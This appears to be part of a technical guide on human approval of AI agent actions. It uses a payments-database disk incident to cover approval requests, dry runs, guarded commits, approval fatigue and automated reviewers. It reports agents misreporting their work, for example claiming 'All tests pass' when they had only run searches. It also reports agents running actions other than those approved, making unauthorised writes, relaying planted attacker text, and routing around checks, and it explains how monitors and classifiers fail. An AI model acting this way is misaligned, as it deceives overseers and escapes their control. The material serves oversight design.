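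*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the name "Evaluative AI" for systems that present evidence for and against each explanation instead of recommending one and defending it. The person has to think harder, but recommendations have a drawback too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' judgements moved towards an AI system's suggestion, and time pressure appeared to strengthen the effect. An operator woken at 3 a.m. is also under time pressure, so it seems sensible to put the evidence above the agent's conclusion, although the study did not test that order.

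The request should also list what nobody has checked. *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis tool for cloud systems, sends engineers a Slack brief with a confidence label, a source for each piece of evidence, numbered fixes and a section on how much of the evidence it covered. In the case of the full disk, if that section said "files outside the tables: not checked", the operator would know where to send the agent next.

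### Why the facts should not come from the agent

Two studies of real coding sessions suggest that an agent's own summary, though the easiest way to produce all this, would often contain mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that its change ensured the database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them.

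Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of their tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. Some also included claims that the logs didn't support, which is more worrying than the omissions, since any summary leaves things out. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when the log showed only searches through the test files. When agents had departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. If the agent in the disk incident planned to copy the rows and check the copy, it might report the check even if it skipped it.

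Both studies used the same collection of sessions, so they don't confirm each other independently. They also examined reports written after the work, while an approval request comes before the step it covers. But a request to delete the rows depends on claims about earlier steps, such as "the copy is complete", and those claims are also reports on finished work.

The agent may also pass on an attacker's words. If its summary repeats text from the logs, a planted sentence such as "security has cleared this deletion" could end up on the approval screen. The runtime should therefore supply every fact it can and label the rest as the agent's account. The agent is still the best source for why it chose to delete rows rather than enlarge the disk, and for what it expects to happen.

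### Dry runs and the way back

A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. Some commands have one built in. For example, git clean removes untracked files but has an option that only lists them. For other commands, the runtime can run the action somewhere it can discard the result.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that shows an approver the effects of a shell command before the approver decides whether to allow it. The system saves the state of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access and records the effects. The approver, another language model, reads a short report of these effects. If it allows the command, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, the system restores the saved state. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of what the command did.

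The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary command also destroyed something. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command but ran safe code.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the dry run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

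When the approver saw only a prediction of a command's effects, it prevented most of the harm but was so unsure that it also blocked most of the harmless tasks. Seeing the observed effects let it distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with "make migrate", and the command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The approver was a model, so these results don't show how much a dry run would help a person, but a person who sees only "make migrate" lacks the same information.

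*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for databases. The command runs inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel, and the transaction stays open while software lists what changed. In the paper's example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a trigger (code that the database runs automatically when data changes) also adds a notification. The notification is on the list but was not approved, so the software cancels both changes. Zhang and colleagues say the agent must not report its own effects, because the check would then depend on the agent's account being accurate.

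That method doesn't suit the full-disk case. The database would have to lock 40 million rows until the operator answered, and the deletion's log records could fill the last 3% of the disk even if the operator refused. The team should instead run the deletion on a separate copy of the database. Some databases can quickly create a copy as a branch, where changes don't affect the original. *BranchBench* (2026) describes an agent that tries different ways of assigning orders to warehouses, each on its own branch. If no copy is available, the runtime can count the rows that match the deletion's conditions, but this count won't include rows that the deletion would also remove from other tables.

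A dry run on a copy can also test whether the fix works. Here it would show that the deletion barely shrinks the table's files, as is usual in PostgreSQL, and so barely helps even if the log table is to blame. But the result is only as current as the copy, and Wu and colleagues point out that a command that depends on the time or on chance may act differently when it runs again.

The dry run doesn't show the operator how to recover. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm described harm that was at least partly permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt show whether and how the user can roll the action back. Saying only that the data is backed up is not enough, since PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume they were stored with. The request should state where the backup is, when it finished,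 how long a restore takes and whether anyone has tried one.

### Four ways to present the same decision

Even a complete set of facts may not help if the operator has to piece them together. Hossain and colleagues tested this by having 80 people review an agent's requests in tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

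The study's main measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve. An interface could lower this rate by making reviewers refuse everything, so the table also gives the share of harmless proposals they approved.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
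| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log of all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The facts from the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The consequence display contained no facts that the log lacked, and reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the display and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences such as task type and workflow length, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organising the facts probably helps, and it appears to save about five seconds per decision, but a team that can build only one of the two would get most of the benefit from a plain log.

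Suppose, as in the earlier rule for when to ask, that an action has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $50,000. Using the consequence display instead of a short description raises the chance of catching the error from 45.0% to 75.8%, which prevents about $308 more in losses per request. The extra 17 seconds of an engineer's time cost about 50 cents, and the additional wrongful refusals cost about $3 if each costs $50. A real operator would probably catch fewer errors than the volunteers did, because real requests are rarely harmful and people get used to approving them. But the short description would be the better choice only if the benefit fell below about $3.50 per request.

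Hossain and colleagues based the display on four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent by quoting the original restriction exactly.
2. Bind the review to the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from the system's records, and check again if they change after approval.
3. Compose the consequence by joining the action and the relevant earlier steps in one statement.
4. Keep every claim checkable by linking it to the recorded events, and show missing evidence as missing.

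In the invoice example, the user wanted the auditor to receive only summary totals. The screen shows this restriction along with a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. The statement does not label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction.

The consequence display did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The disk incident could raise the same problem if the agent copied the log rows from an old backup and checked the copy only against that backup. "The copy passed its check" would be true, but the copy might lack rows that exist only in the live table. The request should list each step,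 from the source of the copy to the deletion.

Reviewers in the study always saw correct statements. A separate test measured how well the monitor that collects the evidence finds violations without reviewers. The monitor records each tool call and tracks which data went into which file. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and the other in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

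When the monitor had the user's own restriction, it caught 69 of the 80 violations that only earlier steps revealed, compared with 30 without it. Incomplete records lowered the figure from 69 to 51. In a real company, some tools won't report everything they do, so the operator may read a statement that leaves out the violation. The user study did not test whether people notice such omissions.

### When a clearer display raises false confidence

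Operators may miss an agent's mistakes even when they can see a list of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the research prototype that includes ActionGuard. In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

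The second study compared three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. An operator could easily make the same mistake with the disk incident, since reading the alerts, metrics, logs and table sizes is a reasonable way to investigate.

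For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the detailed steps and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. But participants judged 77% of the answers correctly, hardly more than the 73% with the old display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old display. The study had 12 participants, so the size of that increase in confidence is very uncertain.

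The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from recorded events and showed no verdicts, and their participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the source of the facts explains the different results. Still, a team can easily avoid putting ticks next to unverified claims, and it should test its display with deliberately wrong statements before relying on it.

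### Two requests to delete the same rows

Suppose the agent has copied the old log rows to other storage and now asks to delete the originals. A poor request might read:

> Old log data has filled the payments database. I have backed it up and confirmed that it is safe to remove. Should I clean up the old rows to restore payments?

A good request for the same action would look like this:

| Part | Content |
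|---|---|
| Action | Delete 40,112,806 rows from the table old_log in the production payments database |
| Evidence against the diagnosis | In the past 7 days, disk use grew by 90 GB and old_log by 0 GB |
| Evidence for the diagnosis | old_log is the largest table (200 GB of a 500 GB disk) |
| Not checked | Files outside the tables |
| Restriction in the ticket | "Don't delete anything from the last two years." |
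| Exact command | DELETE FROM old_log WHERE created_at < '2023-07-01' |
| Dry run on a copy | Newest row deleted: 30 June 2023. No changes to other tables. Size of old_log: 200 GB before, 200 GB after |
| Expected effect (agent's prediction) | Disk use falls from 97% to about 60% |
| Way back | Copy in separate storage, finished at 03:12, same number of rows. Estimated restore time: 2 hours. Nobody has tested a restore |

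The poor request states the cause as a fact. The good one gives the growth figures near the top, so an operator who reads only the first two lines can see that the figures contradict the diagnosis, which is reason enough to refuse.

A good request to delete old rows from a production database uses the word "delete", because "clean up the old rows" is ambiguous. It also gives the number of rows and names the database. It includes the command because the operator could spot a wrong date only there.

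The operator can't check a conclusion like "safe to remove." The good request quotes the restriction and gives the date of the newest row the command would delete. The operator can then see that the deletion respects the two-year limit, so the problem must lie elsewhere.

In the poor request, the only evidence for the backup is the agent's own word. In the good request, the agent gives the time and row count from the storage system and states that nobody has tested a restore. Equal row counts don't prove that the contents match, so a careful operator might also ask for a comparison of the data.

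The good request labels "restore payments" as a prediction and puts it below the dry-run result, which shows that the table's files would stay the same size. Even an operator who still blamed the log table would have to question whether the deletion could bring disk use down to 60%.

The good request takes longer to read, so a team shouldn't send one this long for every write. For reopening a ticket, the action and its target are enough. In this case, the "not checked" line also lets the operator refuse with a specific instruction to leave the log table alone and find out which files outside the tables grew by 90 GB.

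## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

After the operator approves the deletion at step 6, the executor still has to run it. By then the command, the database or the workflow may differ from what the operator had in mind. An approval can fail in four ways after the operator gives it:

| What goes wrong | In the disk incident |
|---|---|
| The action changes | The operator approves deleting rows from before July 2023, but the command that runs has a later date |
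| The system changes | A colleague enlarges the disk while the request is waiting, so the deletion no longer has a purpose |
| The workflow reuses the approval | The operator approved the deletion in a test database, and the workflow applies the same approval to production |
| The workflow takes a path with no stop | Copying the rows fails, and the workflow switches to a fallback that deletes them without asking |

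Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a coding agent and found that it sometimes executed a different action from the one a person had approved.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something the approval relied on, such as a file's content, had changed, but the product still treated the approval as valid. The advisories show that these failures reach real users, but not how common they are, because 13 of the 17 concern a single product.

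A more careful model would not always help. Santos-Grueiro also ran five models with LangChain's standard approval feature and, after the agent had requested a write, changed something the approval depended on. LangChain runs an approved call when the session resumes, without rechecking the approval or the outside system. All 28 affected writes went through. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so it could not stop the write. When Santos-Grueiro added a check at the moment of writing, it blocked all 28.

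### The guarded-commit design

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for software to check an approval just before an irreversible action. Many systems record approvals as interface clicks or log lines. A log line showing that the operator approved something at 03:40 helps an investigator, but the executor can't use it to determine which command the operator meant or which rules applied.

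The design therefore stores each decision as an approval record in a ledger, a list to which software can add entries but never change or remove them. The record ties the decision to the exact action, the evidence on the operator's screen, the version of the approval policy and the path through the workflow. A component called the commit adapter, which does the job of the executor in the disk incident, is the only one that holds the write credential. Before it acts, it checks four conditions:

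1. **Every path is covered.** The path that the workflow took includes the right confirmation point, and so does every other path to the same action.
2. **The policy and records match.** The operator decided under the policy version and the state of the ledger that the system fixed when the workflow run began.
3. **The action is the same.** The hash of the action about to run matches the hash in the approval record.
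4. **Any reuse or automation is valid.** If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, it meets the policy's requirements for that.

If any condition fails, the executor blocks the action. The workflow can then ask a person for a new decision or, if the path was wrong, go back to checking the plan.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. If the operator approves a deletion up to 2023-07-01 but the command that reaches the executor has 2024-07-01, the hashes differ and the command doesn't run.

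The hash protects only what goes into it. The text of a deletion command would be identical for a test database and a production one, so the team has to include the target database in the hash. If a command runs a script, the team has to include the script's contents too. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) advises teams to "bind the action that will be consumed, not merely the approval record".

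A matching hash also can't show that the command will have only the approved effects. The database check by Zhang and colleagues can catch some unapproved effects by comparing the command's actual changes with the approved ones before the changes become permanent. On 12 business tasks with deliberately introduced faults, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Restricting the agent's credentials gives further protection. AWS's operations agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, according to AWS documentation quoted in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026). These credentials would stop the agent from changing a different database server, but not from running a SQL command with a wrong date in it, because AWS permissions don't cover the text of a query.

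### Checking every path

Path coverage requires a map of the workflow showing which steps can follow each one. Before the work begins, a program called the validator traces every route from the start to the write and checks that each includes the required confirmation point.

Suppose the payments team's map has two branches after the operator approves the plan. On the first, the agent copies the log rows, checks the copy and asks the on-call operator to approve the deletion. On the second, used if the storage system is down, the workflow can delete the rows without a copy, but only if a senior database administrator approves. The validator checks that each branch has its own stop with the right approver. If both branches needed the same approver, one stop just before the deletion would cover them.

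When the executor receives the deletion, it also checks the path the workflow took. The runtime reports that path, or the validator reconstructs it from signed records of the steps. The model never supplies the path because it could get it wrong. If the on-call operator approved the deletion on the branch with a copy and the workflow then switched to the branch without one, the approval doesn't count.

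This suits a fixed workflow better than an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. Bindschaedler and colleagues require the map to have no loops, so the team must write out retries as a finite series of steps. But an agent investigating a fault may go back to the logs any number of times. The team can avoid mapping those reads by letting the agent read freely and mapping only the steps that lead to a write. The executor would then refuse any write not on the map.

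*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) warns that an agent recovering from an error can switch to another tool and reach the same sensitive operation by a different route. It recommends sending every route through one common check. The executor provides that check as long as nothing else can write to the database.

### Edits, failures and retries

The operator may want to approve the deletion with an earlier date. In the guarded-commit design, the record then contains separate hashes of the agent's command, the edit and the edited command. Software applies the edit and confirms that it gives the expected result before adding the record to the ledger. The executor runs only the edited command, and any later change invalidates the approval. But the dry run on the operator's screen was for the original command, so the team should repeat it for the edited one.

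A failed request is harder to handle. If the database connection drops halfway through, it may be unclear whether the deletion happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the executor retry with an idempotency key, a value computed from the approval record that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Without one, retrying step 7 could restart the payments service twice and cut off more payments.

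If a colleague has restored the deleted rows before a retry, the retry would delete them again. PostgreSQL doesn't recognise idempotency keys by itself, so the executor would have to save the key in a table in the same transaction as the deletion. On a retry, it would find the key and stop.

A write can also succeed without a ledger entry. In that case, the workflow blocks further writes to the same target or asks for a new review. This is slow during an incident, but an executor that continued could act on incorrect information about the database.

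### Evidence for the design

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans with 333 different branching layouts. They put one of three faults into some of the plans: a missing stop, a stop of the wrong type, or a stop that covered only some of the paths. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. This is a good result for the path-checking algorithm, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and no agent was trying to bypass the executor.

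They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces of past decisions: 236,532 about machine translations, 33,056 about code changes written by agents and 1,447 about writing suggestions. The stored content was available for 252,386 of them, and the replay produced the recorded hash every time. This shows that the system can reconstruct what it stored, but the test is easy to pass because identical data always gives an identical hash.

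The design allows an approval to be reused only if the policy has not changed, the new case matches the old one exactly apart from minor formatting differences, and the original reviewer is still authorised. Each reuse also needs a new record that points to the original decision. In the traces, exact matches would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72.0% of the decisions about writing suggestions. In the writing data, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's actual decision. Evidently, either people answer the same question differently or the match left out something they cared about.

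An automatic rule for low-risk translations did worse. It let short texts skip review if they passed checks on vocabulary and structure. In roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through, the reviewer had recorded a different decision, though some of those differences may have been stylistic. The ledger did make it easy to trace the disagreements to that one rule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare guarded commits with a deployed approval system, so their results do not show that guarded commits prevent more harm than existing systems. The traces lacked proof that reviewers were authorised, so the researchers tested that part of the design with invented credentials. The design assumes that the executor, the validator, the ledger and the component that manages each run can all be trusted, so an attacker who controls any one of them can defeat it. For the payments team, the four conditions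 are a sensible specification to build from, but there is little evidence yet about how well they work in practice.

### Testing the facts again before the write

All four conditions can hold even after the reason for the action has disappeared, because they cover the workflow's own records but not the state of the disk. Implementers have to add a check at execution time that the facts behind the diagnosis are still true.

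*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives an example from insurance. An agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the payment now needs a senior reviewer.

One system records each fact used in a decision and its value at the time. If any of those facts changes, the approval lapses and the system decides again. Other changes don't affect the approval. In five test cases with many irrelevant events, this system cancelled no approvals, while a version that reacted to every change cancelled all five unnecessarily.

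Deciding which facts matter is the hard part. If the team leaves one out, the executor will act on an outdated approval. If it includes too many, or demands exact values, operators will have to approve the same action repeatedly. Disk use changes by the second, so "above 90%" is a better condition than "97%". In one of the 15 harmless cases in the main test by Bhadane and colleagues, the system held an action because the amount had changed, although the new amount was within the same limit.

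In 15 of that test's 42 scripted cases, an approval became invalid after someone had given it. The system held 14 of the affected actions and reversed the effect of the other, which had already started. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, one took effect, compared with 15 in a version that never checked again. The system also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five in the other version. Nine extra reviews are worthwhile if they come with 14 fewer harmful actions, but Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and gave the other version no means of noticing changes. Most real approvals probably don't go out of date, so a team should expect fewer harmful actions prevented per extra review.

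The approval policy can also change while an action is waiting. Bindschaedler and colleagues check an approval against the policy version fixed at the start of the run. Santos-Grueiro counts it as a failure if a waiting action goes ahead after the policy becomes stricter. The old version is the right one for judging the operator's decision afterwards, but the executor should also check the current policy before deleting anything.

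### Closing the gap between check and write

A fact can change between the check and the write. In one set of tests by Santos-Grueiro, approvals and tickets were in separate services. A check before the write caught approvals that someone had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn just after the check. The protected version refused the write in both cases. It obtained a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact action and used it up in the same operation as the write. The whole process typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which nobody would notice after waiting for an operator. However, if someone withdraws the approval after the permission has been issued, the permission can still work until it expires.

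The payments database can count the matching rows in the same transaction as the deletion. It can't check the disk size there because that figure comes from the cloud provider. The executor should read that figure last, though it would still miss a change in the next second. If it deletes the rows in batches, it can repeat the check before each batch and stop partway if the check fails.

The conditions have to allow for changes the approved action itself makes. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two approved writes to the same ticket together. The first write changed the ticket's version number, so the protected system refused the second every time. A rule that exactly 40,112,806 rows must match would likewise block the second batch of the deletion.

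The checks must also all refer to the same approval. Suppose an operator approves the deletion, the supporting figures go out of date, and the agent submits a new request with current figures, which a second operator refuses. If a program checks separately for an approval and for current figures, the deletion passes both checks, although nobody has approved it on the current figures. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in constructed cases, and an executor can avoid it by reading the approval and its conditions from one record.

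It also helps to tell the agent what has changed. When Santos-Grueiro gave agents no notice of a change, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised write in 25 of 36 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero respectively. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, still made 15 unauthorised writes, mostly because it had sent the write before the notice could arrive.

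### The disk grows while the deletion waits

At 03:15, the agent asks to delete the old log rows. The disk is 97% full, and the request expires at 03:45. At 03:31, a colleague who has seen the alerts enlarges the disk by hand from 500 to 800 GB, and payments resume. Unaware of this, the on-call operator opens the request at 03:40, overlooks the growth figures that contradict the diagnosis, and approves the deletion.

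The four guarded-commit conditions all hold. The workflow reached the deletion through the right stop, the policy is the same, the command has not changed, and a person has just approved it. The executor then tests the facts again:

| Condition | At 03:15 | At 03:40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk use is above 90% | 97% | 61% | Fails |
| Disk size is unchanged | 500 GB | 800 GB | Fails |
| Payments are failing | Yes | No | Fails |
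| The command matches the approved number of rows | 40,112,806 | 40,112,806 | Holds |
| The copy has the same number of rows | Yes | Yes | Holds |

The executor cancels the deletion and reports the reason to the operator and the agent. To delete the rows after that, the agent has to submit a new request with the current figures.

The old approval should stay cancelled even if a fact returns to its earlier value. Bhadane and colleagues also apply this rule. If payments failed again at 03:50, the cause would almost certainly not be a full disk, so an approval given for a full disk would not justify acting.

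This check finds facts that have changed but misses facts that the operator misread. If the colleague had left the disk alone, every condition in the table would have held and the executor would have deleted the rows because of a wrong diagnosis. The team could prevent that by requiring, for deletions meant to free space, that the table has grown during the past week. The interceptor could then reject the request before it reached an operator.

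A check after the write is also useful. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends stating in advance what the service should look like after a change and rolling the change back if the service doesn't match that description, because a successful API response doesn't show that the service has recovered.

### A sample approval record

The record for this deletion might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

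```
APPROVAL RECORD 20882

ACTION
  Command          DELETE FROM old_log
                   WHERE created_at < '2023-07-01'
  Target           payments database, production
  Rows matched     40,112,806
  Action hash      7c1e...a904  (command and target)
  Operator's edit  none

EVIDENCE
  Request shown    hash 51bd...0f3c, stored in full
  Restriction      "Don't delete anything from the last two years."

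POLICY AND PATH
  Policy version   14
  Ledger position  20881
  Path             plan approved > rows copied > copy checked
                   > operator stop > delete

DECISION
  Outcome          APPROVED, this action only
  Source           new decision by a person
  Operator         on-call payments engineer, user 4471
  Approved         4 December 2026, 03:40
  Expires          4 December 2026, 03:45
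  Uses allowed     1

TEST AGAIN IMMEDIATELY BEFORE THE WRITE
  Disk use is above 90%
  Disk size is 500 GB
  Payments are failing
  The command matches 40,112,806 rows
  The copy has the same number of rows
  Current policy still allows this approval
  If any test fails: do not run, cancel the approval
```

The executor adds the outcome as a separate entry, because it can't change the record:

```
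EXECUTION ENTRY 20883, for approval record 20882
  03:40  NOT RUN. Disk use 61%, disk size 800 GB,
         payments working. Approval cancelled.
```

The team has to store the request as well as its hash, since nobody can reconstruct the operator's screen from a hash. With both, an investigator can establish that the screen showed the growth figures at 03:40. The idempotency key isn't in the record because the executor computes it from the record's hash.

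A real system may send much less than this when the operator answers. AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines the message that carries a decision back to its operations agent. The message has five fields: approved or rejected, the ID of the request, the ID of the paused tool call, an ID for resuming the session, and the text of the button the user clicked. It doesn't include the command or the evidence, so the service has to find the action through the IDs. The documentation's examples of button text include "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader". A team that offers both should store the operator's choice in its approval record, because an investigator will need it after a second deletion.

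## Keeping review effective when requests are frequent

Approval record 20882 shows that the operator approved the deletion at 03:40, but not whether they had read the request. If it was their sixtieth request of the shift, they may have approved it out of habit. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after answering many of them. It can make an otherwise sound confirmation point ineffective, because the executor runs an approved deletion even if the operator barely looked at the request.

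### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected the plan 39% of the time.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97 of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer approves 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The plan figure suggests that many users read plans and form a view of them, but it doesn't measure caught mistakes, since a user may reject a sound plan because they wanted a different design.

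Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approvals of changes by human programmers fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. But they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

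The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. When a product offers "always allow" after several approvals, those approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than trust.

Many users also choose settings that skip permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved actions that the user's settings had approved automatically. If a team requires approval for every write, users may turn off the prompts and review nothing.

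### One dangerous command among many

To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a separate model allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

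The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

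| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer can block a command, adding an operator who approves requests out of habit to auto mode raises the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. An operator who caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode missed would raise it to 94.5%.

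If people could answer every auto mode block with "approve anyway", and they answered as the testers did in the study, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both auto mode and the testers blocked would stay blocked. People would probably look harder at a command that a reviewer had already flagged, but a team still should not let a single click override a block on a production system.

The testers also blocked only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, where human review was most needed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The difference is uncertain because auto mode missed only six commands, but plausibly the commands that get past a model also look harmless to a person.

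These results may not carry over to operators who guard their own systems. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data to lose, whereas the payments operator is responsible for the database. The testers also had only a prompt, without the growth figures or dry run that a good request contains. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with no other task caught 45 to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the interface. On the other hand, an operator may see a harmful request once in several months, while the testers saw one in every session.

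Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may be due to which testers were still answering, because those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The announcement doesn't specify whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which is the easiest kind for a model to recognise. The deletion at step 6 is harder to recognise because the mistake is in the diagnosis, not the command.

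Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have had a higher rate because they involved more sensitive work.

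### How automated reviewers decide

Auto mode handles an action in four steps, as Anthropic describes them:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do edits to files in the project folder, because version control can undo them.
2. Shell commands, calls to outside tools and most other actions go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tools. The agent can't argue for its action, and text that an attacker has planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier.
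3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it goes through the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

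The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logging and deploying to production without review. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order, so asking why the "api" service had crashed would not authorise a redeployment.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no review. When an action would cross that boundary, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. This reviewer does receive tool results and can run its own read-only checks, so it has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, but planted text can also reach it. The reviewer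 blocks sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broadly weakening security, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one denied action. That approval covers only the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

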